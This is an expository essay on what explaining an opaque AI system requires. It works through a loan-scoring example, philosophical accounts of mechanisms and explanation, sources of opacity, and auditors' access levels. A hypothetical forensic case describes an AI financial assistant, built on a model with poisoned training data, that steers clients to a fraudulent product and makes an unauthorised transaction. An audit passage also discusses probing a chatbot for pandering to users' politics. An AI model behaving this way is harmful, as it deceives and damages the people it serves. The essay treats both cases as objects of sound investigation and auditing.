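# Hidden mechanisms and explanation: what explainer and explainee must be able to see

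## Mechanisms, explanations and the two parties to an explanation

To explain an AI system's output is to give someone an account of why the system produced it. The explainer may be an engineer, a clerk, a separate program or the system itself, and the explainee may be a customer, a doctor, a regulator or a judge. Often one or both of them cannot see how the system works. Philosophers of science, computer scientists and courts have all had to decide what can count as an explanation in that situation.

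Suppose a woman applies for a loan, and a clerk types her income, her debts and the length of her credit history into a scoring system that the lender rents from a software firm. The screen shows a score of 541 and the line "insufficient credit history". The lender refuses anyone below 600, so the clerk refuses the loan and reads the line aloud. Neither he nor the applicant knows how the system arrived at 541. He also doesn't know whether the line reports what lowered the score or a separate program picked it from a list of stock phrases. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) calls a system opaque if the user cannot see how it gets from inputs to outputs, and gives this kind of arrangement, closed-source AI licensed from a firm that keeps its workings private, as an example.

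It is natural to say that the clerk has not explained the refusal, because an explanation needs a mechanism that both people can observe. This view is appealing but vague, and making it precise requires defining some terms, starting with what kind of thing the scoring system is.

### What a trained model is

A model, in this sense, is a mathematical function that takes numbers as inputs, does arithmetic on them, and produces one or more numbers as outputs. The arithmetic also uses other numbers, called weights, which determine how much each input counts.

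Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, work through an example with real data from Portuguese schools and an imaginary researcher, Laura. She wants to predict pupils' mathematics grades from their grades in Portuguese, both on a scale from 0 to 20. Her first model is a straight line,

$$\text{predicted grade} = 10.46 + 0.77\,x,$$

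where $x$ is the distance of a pupil's Portuguese grade from the average of 12.55. A pupil with 15 in Portuguese gets a prediction of about 12.3. Both numbers in the formula have a plain meaning: 10.46 is the prediction for a pupil of average Portuguese, and 0.77 is the rise in the prediction for each extra point.

Laura then tries a neural network with three layers, which takes in all the information she has about each pupil:

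$$\text{predicted grade} = \sigma_3(W_3\,\sigma_2(W_2\,\sigma_1(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2) + b_3)$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out. The network multiplies the inputs $x$ by a grid of weights $W_1$, adds offsets $b_1$, and applies a simple fixed rule $\sigma_1$ (an activation function), such as "replace every negative number with zero". The resulting numbers are the activations of the first layer. The second layer takes them as inputs and does the same with its own weights, and the third layer outputs the predicted grade. The network predicts better than the line, with a mean squared error on new pupils of 8.9 against 16.0, so the typical error falls from about four grade points to about three. But Laura cannot say what any single weight means, because a high value in one cell of $W_1$ may raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference, depending on the rest of the network.

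Laura chose a form with so few parts that she can say what each one does, and a fitting procedure found the number 0.77. With a network, programmers choose the architecture (how many layers, how they connect, which activation functions) and a training procedure. Training starts from arbitrary weights, compares the model's outputs with known answers, such as which past borrowers repaid, and repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that shrinks the error. The final weights are the rule that turns an application into a score. Nobody wrote that rule down, and an engineer who prints out every weight will not find a line that reads "short credit history: subtract 40". Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have the same components in far larger numbers. They take in text as numbers and output probabilities for the next fragment of text.

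### What counts as the mechanism

The clerk and the applicant are missing what philosophers of science call a mechanism. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Its examples come from biology. In one, a neuron releases molecules, which drift across a gap, bind to receptors on the next neuron and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities; releasing, drifting and binding are activities; the spacing and order of events are the organisation.

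*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies the definition to neural networks, and it fits the lender's model fairly well. The process starts with an application on file and the trained weights in place, and it ends with the output, 541. The entities are the inputs, weights and activations. The activities are multiplying, adding and applying the fixed rules, and the organisation is the order of the layers. A mechanism, then, is the parts, activities and organisation by which a system turns inputs into outputs.

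Strict mechanists object that a network is a piece of mathematics, which ordinary computers simulate with matrix operations, and not a genuine mechanism. They argue that a complete mechanistic account would have to include the physical parts that carry out the computation. Rabiza replies that a description of the computation still counts as a mechanism sketch, with some structural detail deliberately left out, and that the omitted physical detail seldom matters for explaining what an AI system does. That seems right for the applicant, who doesn't need to know the voltages in the chip.

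The choice of where a mechanism begins and ends matters more. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability research on language systems, defines a mechanism as a process that relates two states of the system. The mechanism may therefore be the whole model, one layer, or the step that splits text into pieces, and an explanation may cover only part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) similarly holds that what belongs to a mechanism depends on the phenomenon in question. At the lender's desk, the refusal and the score are separate phenomena. If the applicant asks, the clerk can fully explain why a score of 541 led to a refusal, because he knows the cut-off, but to explain why she scored 541 he has only the line on the screen.

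### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Suppose a short credit history did lower the applicant's score. The applicant might still ask why people with short histories would be more likely to default. That question is about borrowers, and the model may not help answer it. Freiesleben and colleagues call explaining the model "model audit" and using it to learn about the world "scientific inference", and say that current research often conflates them. With Laura's straight line, this confusion does little harm. The number 0.77 describes the model's arithmetic and, if the line's assumptions hold, also how strongly the two grades are associated among pupils (though not whether one causes the other). In a network, a description of the individual parts may not also describe the world, because those parts need not represent anything outside the network. For example, one unit in an image-recognition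 network responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees.

The conditions tested below concern the model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) observes that "explanation" in the machine-learning literature also generally refers to how a model works, not how the world works. Such an explanation can be right when the model is wrong. If a typing error in the training data taught the system to mark down people from one town, the error is the correct explanation of their low scores, but it gives no information about who repays loans.

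Justifying a behavior is also different from explaining what caused it. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) separate "why did this behavior manifest?" from "why is this behavior correct?". A lender who answers the applicant with statistics linking short credit histories to defaults has defended the score but may have said nothing about what produced it.

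### The explainer and the explainee

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what philosophy and psychology can teach the field, uses "explainer" for the party who gives an explanation and "explainee" for the party who receives it. The explainer may account for its own decisions or for someone else's. Miller also divides explaining into a cognitive process of working out the causes of an event and selecting a few of them, and a social process of getting that knowledge across. At the lender's desk, the clerk does only the social part. The cognitive part, if anyone or anything did it, happened at the software firm.

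*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines its terms so that the system that explains can be different from the system that needs explaining. For example, a smart-home app may notify the owner after a coffee machine fails to fill an order. The paper defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to someone's understanding of a matter, in a given context and for a given goal. Neither this definition nor the four earlier ones it compares mentions seeing a mechanism, so anyone who thinks explanation requires seeing one needs an argument beyond these standard definitions.

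An explanation can also fail to reach the explainee. Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful when the explainee's mental model, her picture of what led to the behaviour, is coherent, meaning that further observations do not contradict it. If the applicant returns two years later with a longer credit history and an otherwise identical file, and scores 541 again, the result contradicts her mental model, and by this standard the explanation has failed. However, an explanation that nobody tests in this way may still count as successful, and Jacovi and colleagues accept that faithfulness (reporting what in fact produced the output) is useful for success but not necessary.

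### Inspecting, inferring and being told

A person can come to know a mechanism by inspecting it, inferring it from evidence, or hearing about it from someone who knows.

Rabiza describes a good example of inspection, a study by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. The team examined the weights around a group of units that detect curves in an image-recognition network and traced how simpler line detectors feed into them. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the same design. The handmade curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones.

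Machamer and colleagues illustrate inference with an example from the history of biology. In 1954 James Watson proposed that RNA has holes of various shapes, and that amino acids line up in the right order to form a protein by dropping into the holes that fit them. Biologists found evidence against this without looking for the holes. They found that the RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA sits, is very similar from species to species, although the DNA differs a great deal. Such uniform RNA was unlikely to have holes different enough to put the amino acids of different proteins in their different orders. The clerk could try a cruder form of inference by entering the application again with a longer credit history and seeing whether the score changes.

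Being told is the most common way to learn about a hidden mechanism, and the easiest to overlook. Miller quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who describes explaining as an act in which someone with information about an event's causal history "tries to convey it to someone else". If an engineer at the software firm had traced the score and told the clerk what lowered it, the clerk would know something about the mechanism without having seen any of it. The line on his screen does not give him that knowledge, even if it is true, unless he has some reason to think that the line depends on how the system computed the score.

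The word "observable" does not distinguish inspecting a mechanism from inferring its state. In control theory, the engineering of systems with feedback, a system is observable when its outputs are enough to work out its internal state. Sensors at the two ends of a road tunnel, for example, let an engineer estimate the traffic inside without a camera. In that sense people can "observe" a mechanism that nobody can inspect. Doran and colleagues seem to have inspection in mind when they call mechanisms "invisible". *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) falls somewhere between. It contrasts explanations that represent facts about the underlying mechanism with "exoplanations", statements that look like explanations but have no grounding in it. Yet its examples of the grounded kind include LIME, a method that varies a model's inputs and records what happens to the outputs without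 looking inside the model, so its standard does not require inspecting the mechanism.

### The claim under test

The vague answer about the clerk was that an explanation needs a mechanism both people can observe. It therefore places one condition on the explainer and one on the explainee, and each condition has a strong and a weak form.

| | Strong form (inspection) | Weak form (warranted knowledge) |
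|---|---|---|
| Explainer condition | An explainer can explain why a system produced an output only if the explainer can inspect the mechanism that produced it. | An explainer can explain why a system produced an output only if the explainer has some warranted knowledge of that mechanism, whether from inspection, inference or testimony. |
| Explainee condition | The explanation succeeds only if the explainee, too, can inspect the mechanism. | The explanation succeeds only if the explainee, too, has some warranted knowledge of the mechanism. |

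"Warranted" excludes lucky guesses. If the explainer is a program, the equivalent requirement is that its explanations depend reliably on the facts about the mechanism. "Some" is a weak requirement, but a record of which inputs go with which outputs does not meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls such a description a phenomenal model, because it leaves out the internal causal structure. It is harder to say how much experiments from outside the mechanism can reveal beyond such a record.

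The two-sided wording sharpens an intuition, and no author named above holds it as a thesis. Machamer and colleagues hold that describing the mechanism for a phenomenon explains the phenomenon, which makes such a description sufficient for an explanation. The explainer condition requires that the description be necessary, and they expressly decline to claim that all explanations describe mechanisms.

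The strong and weak conditions call for different evidence. One good explanation from somebody who never inspected the mechanism would refute the strong explainer condition but not the weak one. The weak explainee condition is unclear about timing. If the explainee must know about the mechanism before the explanation starts, hardly anyone who needs an explanation could receive one. On the more charitable reading, she only has to know something about it afterwards. A truthful explainer whom she has reason to trust can then meet the condition just by talking to her, and the condition begins to look like part of what it means for an explanation to succeed.

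The clerk doesn't know where his line came from, so he fails both forms of the explainer condition. If the software firm's engineer explains it to him by telephone, he meets the weak form but still fails the strong one. If he then repeats the engineer's account to the applicant, and she has reason to believe him, she is in the same position as he is, one step further from the engineer. She still has no explanation under the strong conditions, but the weak ones don't prevent her from having one.

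## Why a mechanism is hidden, and how much of it can be disclosed

The engineer who traced the score, the clerk who heard about it by telephone and the applicant know different amounts about the same system. Whether its mechanism is hidden depends on who is asking and when, since even the engineer didn't know what had lowered the score until he traced it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys included both points in a definition of opacity that later writers on machine learning have adopted.

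### Opaque to whom, and when

In 2004, Humphreys called many computer simulations opaque because most of their steps are "not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, 2026). In 2009 he made opacity relative to a person and a time, calling a process opaque to a person X at a time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements", and essentially opaque if X could not come to know them all. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out that this is a practical limit, which depends on X's time, money and computing power. It also clarifies the vague phrase "epistemically relevant" by counting an element as relevant if a person who knows it can cite it to explain another element or the final output.

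The word "all" makes the definition very demanding. Suppose the engineer has found that a short credit history accounts for most of the applicant's missing points, but he hasn't worked out how the network combines history with income. The system is still opaque to him, but he knows something about the mechanism, which is all the weak explainer condition requires. So someone may be able to explain what a system did even if it is opaque. Whether they can depends on which elements are missing and why.

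*Grounds for trust* (2019) distinguishes two ways in which a person may not know the steps of a process. The person may have no access to them, as when a formula is kept in a locked file, or may have access to them all but be unable to survey them, as with a printout of a billion weights.

### Secrecy, training and mismatch

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) lists as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), she separated them because they call for different remedies.

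In the simplest of these, concealment, somebody knows how the system works and won't tell. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many details of the most capable AI systems are legitimately confidential. But *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that secrecy also lets decision-makers hide lapses and biases, and that technical difficulty makes these easier to hide. For example, a lender might truthfully tell an applicant that nobody can read a neural network's weights, but not tell her which facts about her the network received or what its designers trained it to predict, which she could have understood. The same paper adds that designers may deliberately choose a hard-to-understand system when a transparent one would have worked nearly as well.

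Technical illiteracy means that the user lacks the training to understand the system. The label is a little narrow. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that a system may be understandable in principle but opaque in practice, and that illiteracy is only one of the human limits that matter. For example, a statistician with ten minutes to check a long model may do no better than the clerk.

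Cognitive mismatch remains even when an expert has full access and plenty of time. Burrell contrasts the mathematics of machine learning, which adjusts very many numbers at once, with "the demands of human-scale reasoning". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) traces how Humphreys came to call a similar problem in neural networks "representational opacity". A network encodes its inputs as lists of numbers, called embeddings. These may stand for quantities that have no clear meaning to scientists in the field, so a scientist can have the list without knowing what it represents.

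Concealment and mismatch can occur separately, so there are four combinations. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with neither. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a formula that gives each input one weight, and auditors can inspect those weights to see which facts raise a score. The table compares it with three other kinds of system, from the standpoint of an analyst with statistical training who works outside the company.

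| | Intelligible to the analyst | Not intelligible to the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed** | The Allegheny tool, whose weights auditors can inspect | An open-weight language model, which anyone can download |
| **Withheld** | A short points formula that a credit-scoring firm keeps secret | A language model that customers can query but not inspect |

Publishing the secret points formula would immediately remove the obstacle, and somebody at the firm could already explain a score. Publishing a language model's weights would only move the model from the bottom right of the table to the top right.

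The line between the columns isn't sharp. Rystrøm and colleagues note that a person may be unable to follow thousands of intersecting hand-written rules or a regression with thousands of variables. For the applicant, who has no statistical training, even the Allegheny tool might belong in the right-hand column. Parts of one system can also fall in different cells. A lender's network may have unreadable weights and a readable list of inputs, and the lender may withhold both.

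### Words from a system that stays opaque

Doran and colleagues classify systems by what the user gets, which for some systems includes something to read besides the output. Opaque systems include closed software like the lender's and any other system that gives no insight when someone inspects it. A system is interpretable if the user can see, study and understand how the mathematics turns inputs into outputs. The straight line that Laura fitted to school grades is interpretable, but a deep neural network would not be for most users.

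Mistakes are most likely with their third category, comprehensible systems. A comprehensible system accompanies its output with symbols, usually words or images, that help the user relate the output to properties of the input. In their example, the symbols name objects in a photograph, and the user notices that these are things often found in a factory. She makes that connection from what she already knows about factories, so comprehensibility comes in degrees and varies with the user.

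Doran and colleagues state that a comprehensible system can be opaque. The lender's system is comprehensible because the words "insufficient credit history" let the clerk and the applicant connect the score with something in her file, but its mechanism remains hidden. The definition doesn't require the symbols to depend on the computation that produced the score. A program that picked a stock phrase at random would also count as comprehensible whenever the phrase happened to suit the applicant.

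Doran and colleagues worry instead that interpretable and comprehensible systems both leave the user to put the explanation together, and that users with different background knowledge may put together different ones. They therefore propose a fourth category, "truly explainable" systems, which do this reasoning themselves. A reasoning engine would look up the emitted symbols in a store of facts about the field and deduce how they bear on the decision. For the lender, the store might contain the rule that a short credit history gives little evidence of repayment, and the engine would combine this rule with the applicant's file to derive a reason for her low score.

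That would spare the clerk some guesswork, but it wouldn't make the explanation faithful. Even if the deduction were flawless, the network could have marked her down for something else, such as her postcode. Doran and colleagues also mention research that extracts symbolic rules from the network itself. Reasoning from those rules would reflect the mechanism insofar as the rules match what the network does.

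### Algorithm, code and run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel examines what even skilled creators and users of a program may not know about it, setting aside concealment and lack of training. She distinguishes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data used.

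Suppose the software firm had sold the lender a simple points formula instead of a network. The program starts at 500, adds a point for every $1,000 of yearly income, takes off a point for every $500 of debt, and adds a point for each month of credit history, up to 100. The applicant earns $41,000 and owes $10,000, and her file shows 20 months of history:

$$500 + 41 - 20 + 20 = 541$$

Anyone who knows this rule has functional transparency. An engineer with structural transparency also knows how the code implements the rule. One function subtracts the date the applicant opened her first account from today's date and rounds down to whole months, another applies the limit of 100, and a third adds up the points.

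Run transparency requires knowing what data the program received that morning. Suppose the credit bureau had mistakenly sent the opening date of the applicant's newest account, and her credit history was really 85 months long. With the correct date, her score would have been 606, and the clerk would have approved the loan. Nobody could find the error by studying the formula or the code, because both are correct. Creel's own examples include cosmic rays that flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data. She also discusses risk scores used in sentencing that count prior arrests. If the police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the arrest data bias the scores, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this.

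In practice, one of the three forms can be present without another. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey calculated the same model with two standard cosmology packages, one written in the programming language C and the other in Fortran. They had a good grasp of the algorithm both packages were meant to carry out but a poor grasp of the code, and comparing the results uncovered coding errors that the field had not noticed.

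A neural network is roughly the opposite case. With the weights and an input image, an engineer can trace the response of every unit, at least in a smaller network, and in that sense knows how the code runs. He still may not know what rule the units jointly carry out, so Creel concludes that he lacks functional transparency. He does know the algorithm that trained the network. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) calls the training procedure transparent and notes that students in a first course often have to program it themselves. This is compatible with the claim in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) that even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how a network learns. A designer can know every instruction in the training procedure and not understand why it led to these weights on this data.

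Humphreys hoped that breaking a process into steps would make its algorithm clear. Creel replies that anyone can break a program into steps, because a computer's path through the code is always traceable, but that this often doesn't help. Checking every step of a long program could take more than a lifetime, and even then the checker might not see how the steps interact or how much each contributed. She also criticises a stricter test by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who asks whether a person could work through all the calculations behind a prediction in a reasonable time. A program might pass this test on one easy path, such as one that leads straight to an error message, and be baffling on all the others.

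This objection is strong if the question is whether the whole program is transparent. But the applicant only wants to know why she scored 541, and someone who has traced the one path her file took may be able to tell her, even if he knows little about the rest of the program.

People can also gain one form of transparency without the other two. Google researchers once generated pictures that an image-recognition network would label "dumbbell", and these showed forearms and biceps attached to the weights. The researchers suspected that every dumbbell in the training photographs had an arm holding it. Creel counts this as run transparency because it reveals something about the training data, although the run in question is the one that trained the network, not the classification of a particular photograph. The pictures did not show which of the network's units to change, so the natural remedy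 was to add photographs of dumbbells without arms and train again.

### Degrees of access

Having access to a system is different from understanding it, and AI auditors have terms for describing access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) took the terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from security and software testing, and added "outside-the-box".

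With black-box access, an auditor can choose inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as selected activations or the probabilities the model gave to different outputs. White-box access covers all the weights, activations and gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would change another, and lets the auditor train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights.

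Later papers have adapted the scheme. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about it and time to study it as separate dimensions. The lowest level, AL1, combines black-box access with minimal information, AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. Access is of little use to evaluators who don't have time to finish their work. A European Union code of practice requires at least 20 business days for most external evaluations, but outside evaluators of the language model Claude Sonnet 4 had one week.

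Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use the same colour terms with different meanings. Their grey-box investigator has the logs, the prompts and the records of a system's actions, but none of the model's internals. Casper and colleagues would class most of that as outside-the-box access. A "grey-box finding" may therefore rest on activations in one report and on log files in another.

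The next table applies Casper and colleagues' levels to a loan-scoring network. The first row is an addition to their levels, for people who cannot send any inputs.

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support alone |
|---|---|---|
| One output, no queries | "Your score was 541." | "Your short credit history lowered it." |
| Black-box | "With four more years of history and the same file otherwise, the system returns 610." | "No applicant loses points because of her postcode." |
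| Grey-box | "Behind the score, the model rated default only slightly more probable than repayment." | "These units, which the firm did not disclose, made the difference." |
| White-box | "Switching off these units raises your score by 50 points." | "The network learned this from biased lending records." |
| Outside-the-box | "The training data included very few borrowers with short histories." | "That is what lowered your score." |

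*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because such access provides concrete evidence about the specific system. One bad output shows that a fault exists, but Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can show that a fault is absent unless the auditor makes further assumptions about the system. Queries also can't show which component produced an output. A chatbot's refusal to answer, for example, may come from the language model or from a filter that screens its outputs.

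*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls black-box results faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only for the version the auditor queries. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that a provider may silently update a model between an incident and the investigation. They propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties an output to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents behind it. Without one, an investigator who reproduces the applicant's refusal may be explaining a different model's behaviour.

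White-box access lets an investigator look for information inside the model. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, she can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to the internals, she can train a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether a user has called himself conservative or liberal. If no classifier succeeds, the chatbot is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's stated politics. This is better evidence than many conversations without pandering, though the classifiers may have failed only because they were too simple.

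Even full access to a model's internals doesn't reveal how its weights were produced. Casper and colleagues list evaluations of data and source code as impossible with white-box access alone. These evaluations need outside-the-box access, which includes training data, source code and documentation. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. Documentation may also show that a developer relied on an unrepresentative group of people to produce training data, which suggests biases to look for. But signs of bias in a dataset don't show that it affected a given applicant's score.

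How much outside-the-box access reveals depends on the type of system. The source code of the points formula contains the whole rule, so anyone who reads it and has the applicant's file can fully explain her score. A neural network's source code contains the architecture and training procedure, but the rule is in the weights. Casper and colleagues put source code in the same category for both types of system, which suits the trained models they study but would understate how much the code of a hand-written program reveals.

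### One system, several recipients

Calling a model a black box is incomplete without saying for whom, because a developer discloses things to particular people. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* calls opacity "perspectival" when it arises only for some users. According to Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, a developer's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, regulators have one or the other, and independent researchers and ordinary users have black-box access.

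The loan applicant has less than any of them. Unlike the clerk, she has one score for one file and can't send another, so she can't experiment. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) compare telling a borrower only that the algorithm's output was "no" to telling a child that he can't have more candy "because I said so".

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical incident investigated by three parties with different access to the system. A financial advice firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's language model. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider has the weights and training data, and links the behaviour to poisoned examples in the data used for the model's final training. The firm has logs, prompts and the store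 of documents that the assistant consults. It finds that a suspicious document in the store doesn't reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that its policy checks ran as configured. The regulator has only the outputs and whatever the firm passes on. It builds a substitute model and shows that the harmful pattern is systematic, but can't tell whether the cause lay in the original model or in its inputs.

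Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade these conclusions as high, medium and low confidence. The grades are part of their constructed scenario, and nobody has yet tested their procedure on a collection of real investigations. Still, the differences between the three investigators are believable, and they don't depend on skill. The regulator could have the best analysts of the three and still be unable to separate the two causes.

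The provider has the weights, but the firm holds the clients' histories and the document store, so the provider may need the firm's cooperation to learn what the model had been given when it went wrong. Some evidence disappears quickly. The activations behind an output may last less than a second, and the full text a model received is usually lost unless somebody logged it. Weights and training data last much longer, but they usually stay with the developer. The people first affected by an incident therefore tend to have the least access to the evidence that would best explain it.

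Disclosures to different recipients can differ in form as well as in amount. Doran and colleagues compare an AI system to a doctor, who tells a patient a few high-level findings but gives other doctors the technical steps from test results to diagnosis. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that audits of leading AI companies produce full reports for boards, executives and some regulators, and summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. They also rank audits on four levels by how much the auditors must take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and at the highest they could rule out any significant deception by it. The top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. A member of the public who reads the summary of a lower-level audit is trusting the auditors, who have trusted the company on some points.

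## Whether the explainer must know the mechanism

The clerk at the lender's desk can do more than read a stock phrase aloud. Suppose he enters the applicant's file again with four more years of credit history, and the system returns 610 instead of 541. He still hasn't seen a single weight. According to the strong explainer condition he still can't explain her score, and no number of further experiments would help. The argument for that conclusion has three premises:

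1. To explain an output is to say what produced it.
2. What produced the output is the system's internal mechanism.
3. A person can say with warrant what a mechanism is only if she has access to it.

If all three premises are true, a person can explain an output only if she has access to the mechanism. The strength of this conclusion depends on what "access" means. If it means inspection, the conclusion is the strong condition, but premise 3 is a bold claim. If it also includes inference and testimony, premise 3 is close to a truism, but the conclusion is only the weak condition.

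Creel argues that mechanistic explanations require a person to identify parts and the causal relations among them, and that someone who has only the inputs and outputs of a completely opaque system can't identify either. Inputs and outputs are therefore "not a sufficient basis for explanation on some leading accounts". She concludes that if good causal explanations require identifying mechanisms, they require some degree of transparency.

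She adds a practical reason for wanting access. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider keep only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second, and some have considered letting a neural network choose which to keep. If the network threw away interesting collisions for a bad reason, its record of successes might not reveal the mistake. This is a good reason to look inside the network, but it doesn't show that explanation always requires it.

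### Laws and why-questions

Premise 1 has well-known rivals. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to deduce it from true statements, including at least one law of nature that the deduction needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives his example of a law, that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure. From this law and the fact that someone heated a particular gas under constant pressure, it follows that the gas expanded. A chemist who had never heard of molecules could give that explanation. Hempel also accepted statistical explanations, as long as they made the event highly probable.

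The clerk might try something similar. If 95 per cent of applicants with short credit histories score below 600, the applicant's low score was to be expected. But Hempel required a law, and he contrasted laws with accidental truths such as "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", which doesn't explain why any one member is bald. The clerk's figure could be accidental in the same way. Perhaps people with short histories also tended to have large debts, and the debts lowered their scores.

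Hempel's account has a larger problem, which is that it counts too much as explanation. A person can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the laws of optics, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Craver adds in *When mechanistic models explain* that a model of a rooster's daily rhythms reliably predicts the sunrise without explaining it. The clerk might find that a rival agency's score always falls within five points of this one. He could then predict the applicant's score accurately without knowing why she got it. These cases lack a causal connection running in the right direction, so they support premise 1.

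Hempel's reply to his critic Michael Scriven is more useful to the clerk. Scriven pointed out that a man can explain why an inkwell fell over by saying that he knocked the desk with his knee, without mentioning any law. Hempel answered that this explanation tacitly claims that some law connects such knocks with such spills. If so, people can explain an event by relying on a law they can't state. A defender of mechanisms could similarly say that "your short history lowered your score" tacitly claims that some mechanism connects the two. But then the speaker wouldn't have to know what the mechanism is.

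Some explanations don't concern how an outcome was produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) discusses the philosopher Marc Lange's example that nobody can divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children because 23 is not divisible by three. Similarly, if a system gives whole-number scores from 300 to 850, there are 551 possible scores, so any 552 applicants must include two with the same score. That fully explains why a lender with 552 applicants found a tie. Premise 1 is therefore false of some questions about outputs, although this kind of counting can't explain why one applicant scored 541.

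In his 1980 account, Bas van Fraassen makes explanation depend on what the questioner wants to know. He treats an explanation as the answer to a why-question, and a why-question has three parts: the fact in question, a set of alternatives to it, and a "relevance relation", the kind of connection the questioner has in mind. "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean "why this one, when the one beside it is straight?" or "why now, when it was straight before?" The questioner may also want to know what the shape is for.

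How much of the mechanism an explainer must know depends on the alternative the question raises. Suppose the applicant asks why she scored 541 when her sister scored 650. The same weights processed both files, so the clerk can look for the answer in the differences between them. If she asks why she scored 541 when the same file scored 650 last year, the file can't explain the change because it is the same. The software firm may have changed the model, and then only someone who knows about that change can answer her.

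Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen put no limits on the relevance relation, so someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can reply that current science rules this relation out, but then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is mostly the appeal to accepted science that separates explanations from non-explanations. The encyclopedia also notes that interests clearly affect which question a person asks, but it is much more controversial that they affect whether a given answer is right once the question is fixed. When the applicant asks what produced her score, a lender can't make the stock phrase correct by being interested in something else, so premise 1 stands for her question.

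### Changing an input

Premise 2, that the internal mechanism is what produced the output, leaves out the input. In the earlier example of the points formula, the program worked correctly, and the applicant's score was low because the credit bureau had sent the wrong date.

James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation gives a general reason for counting inputs as explanations. On this theory, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is an experimental change to C that affects E, if at all, only through C. A causal explanation then needs a true causal generalisation, $E = f(C)$, and the actual value of C, which together imply the actual value of E. It must also show how E would have differed if C had been different, and so answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

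The clerk's experiment fits this pattern. Let $h$ be the applicant's credit history in months, with everything else in her file held fixed. He has found that

$$f(h) = 541 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(h + 48) = 610.$$

He knows only two values of the function, but he can use them to answer a question about what would have happened if things had been different. If the system uses only the entries he controls, his experiment is also better controlled than most medical trials, because he can change one entry and leave the rest of the file unchanged. On Woodward's theory, he can now explain, at least in part, why she scored 541 and not 610.

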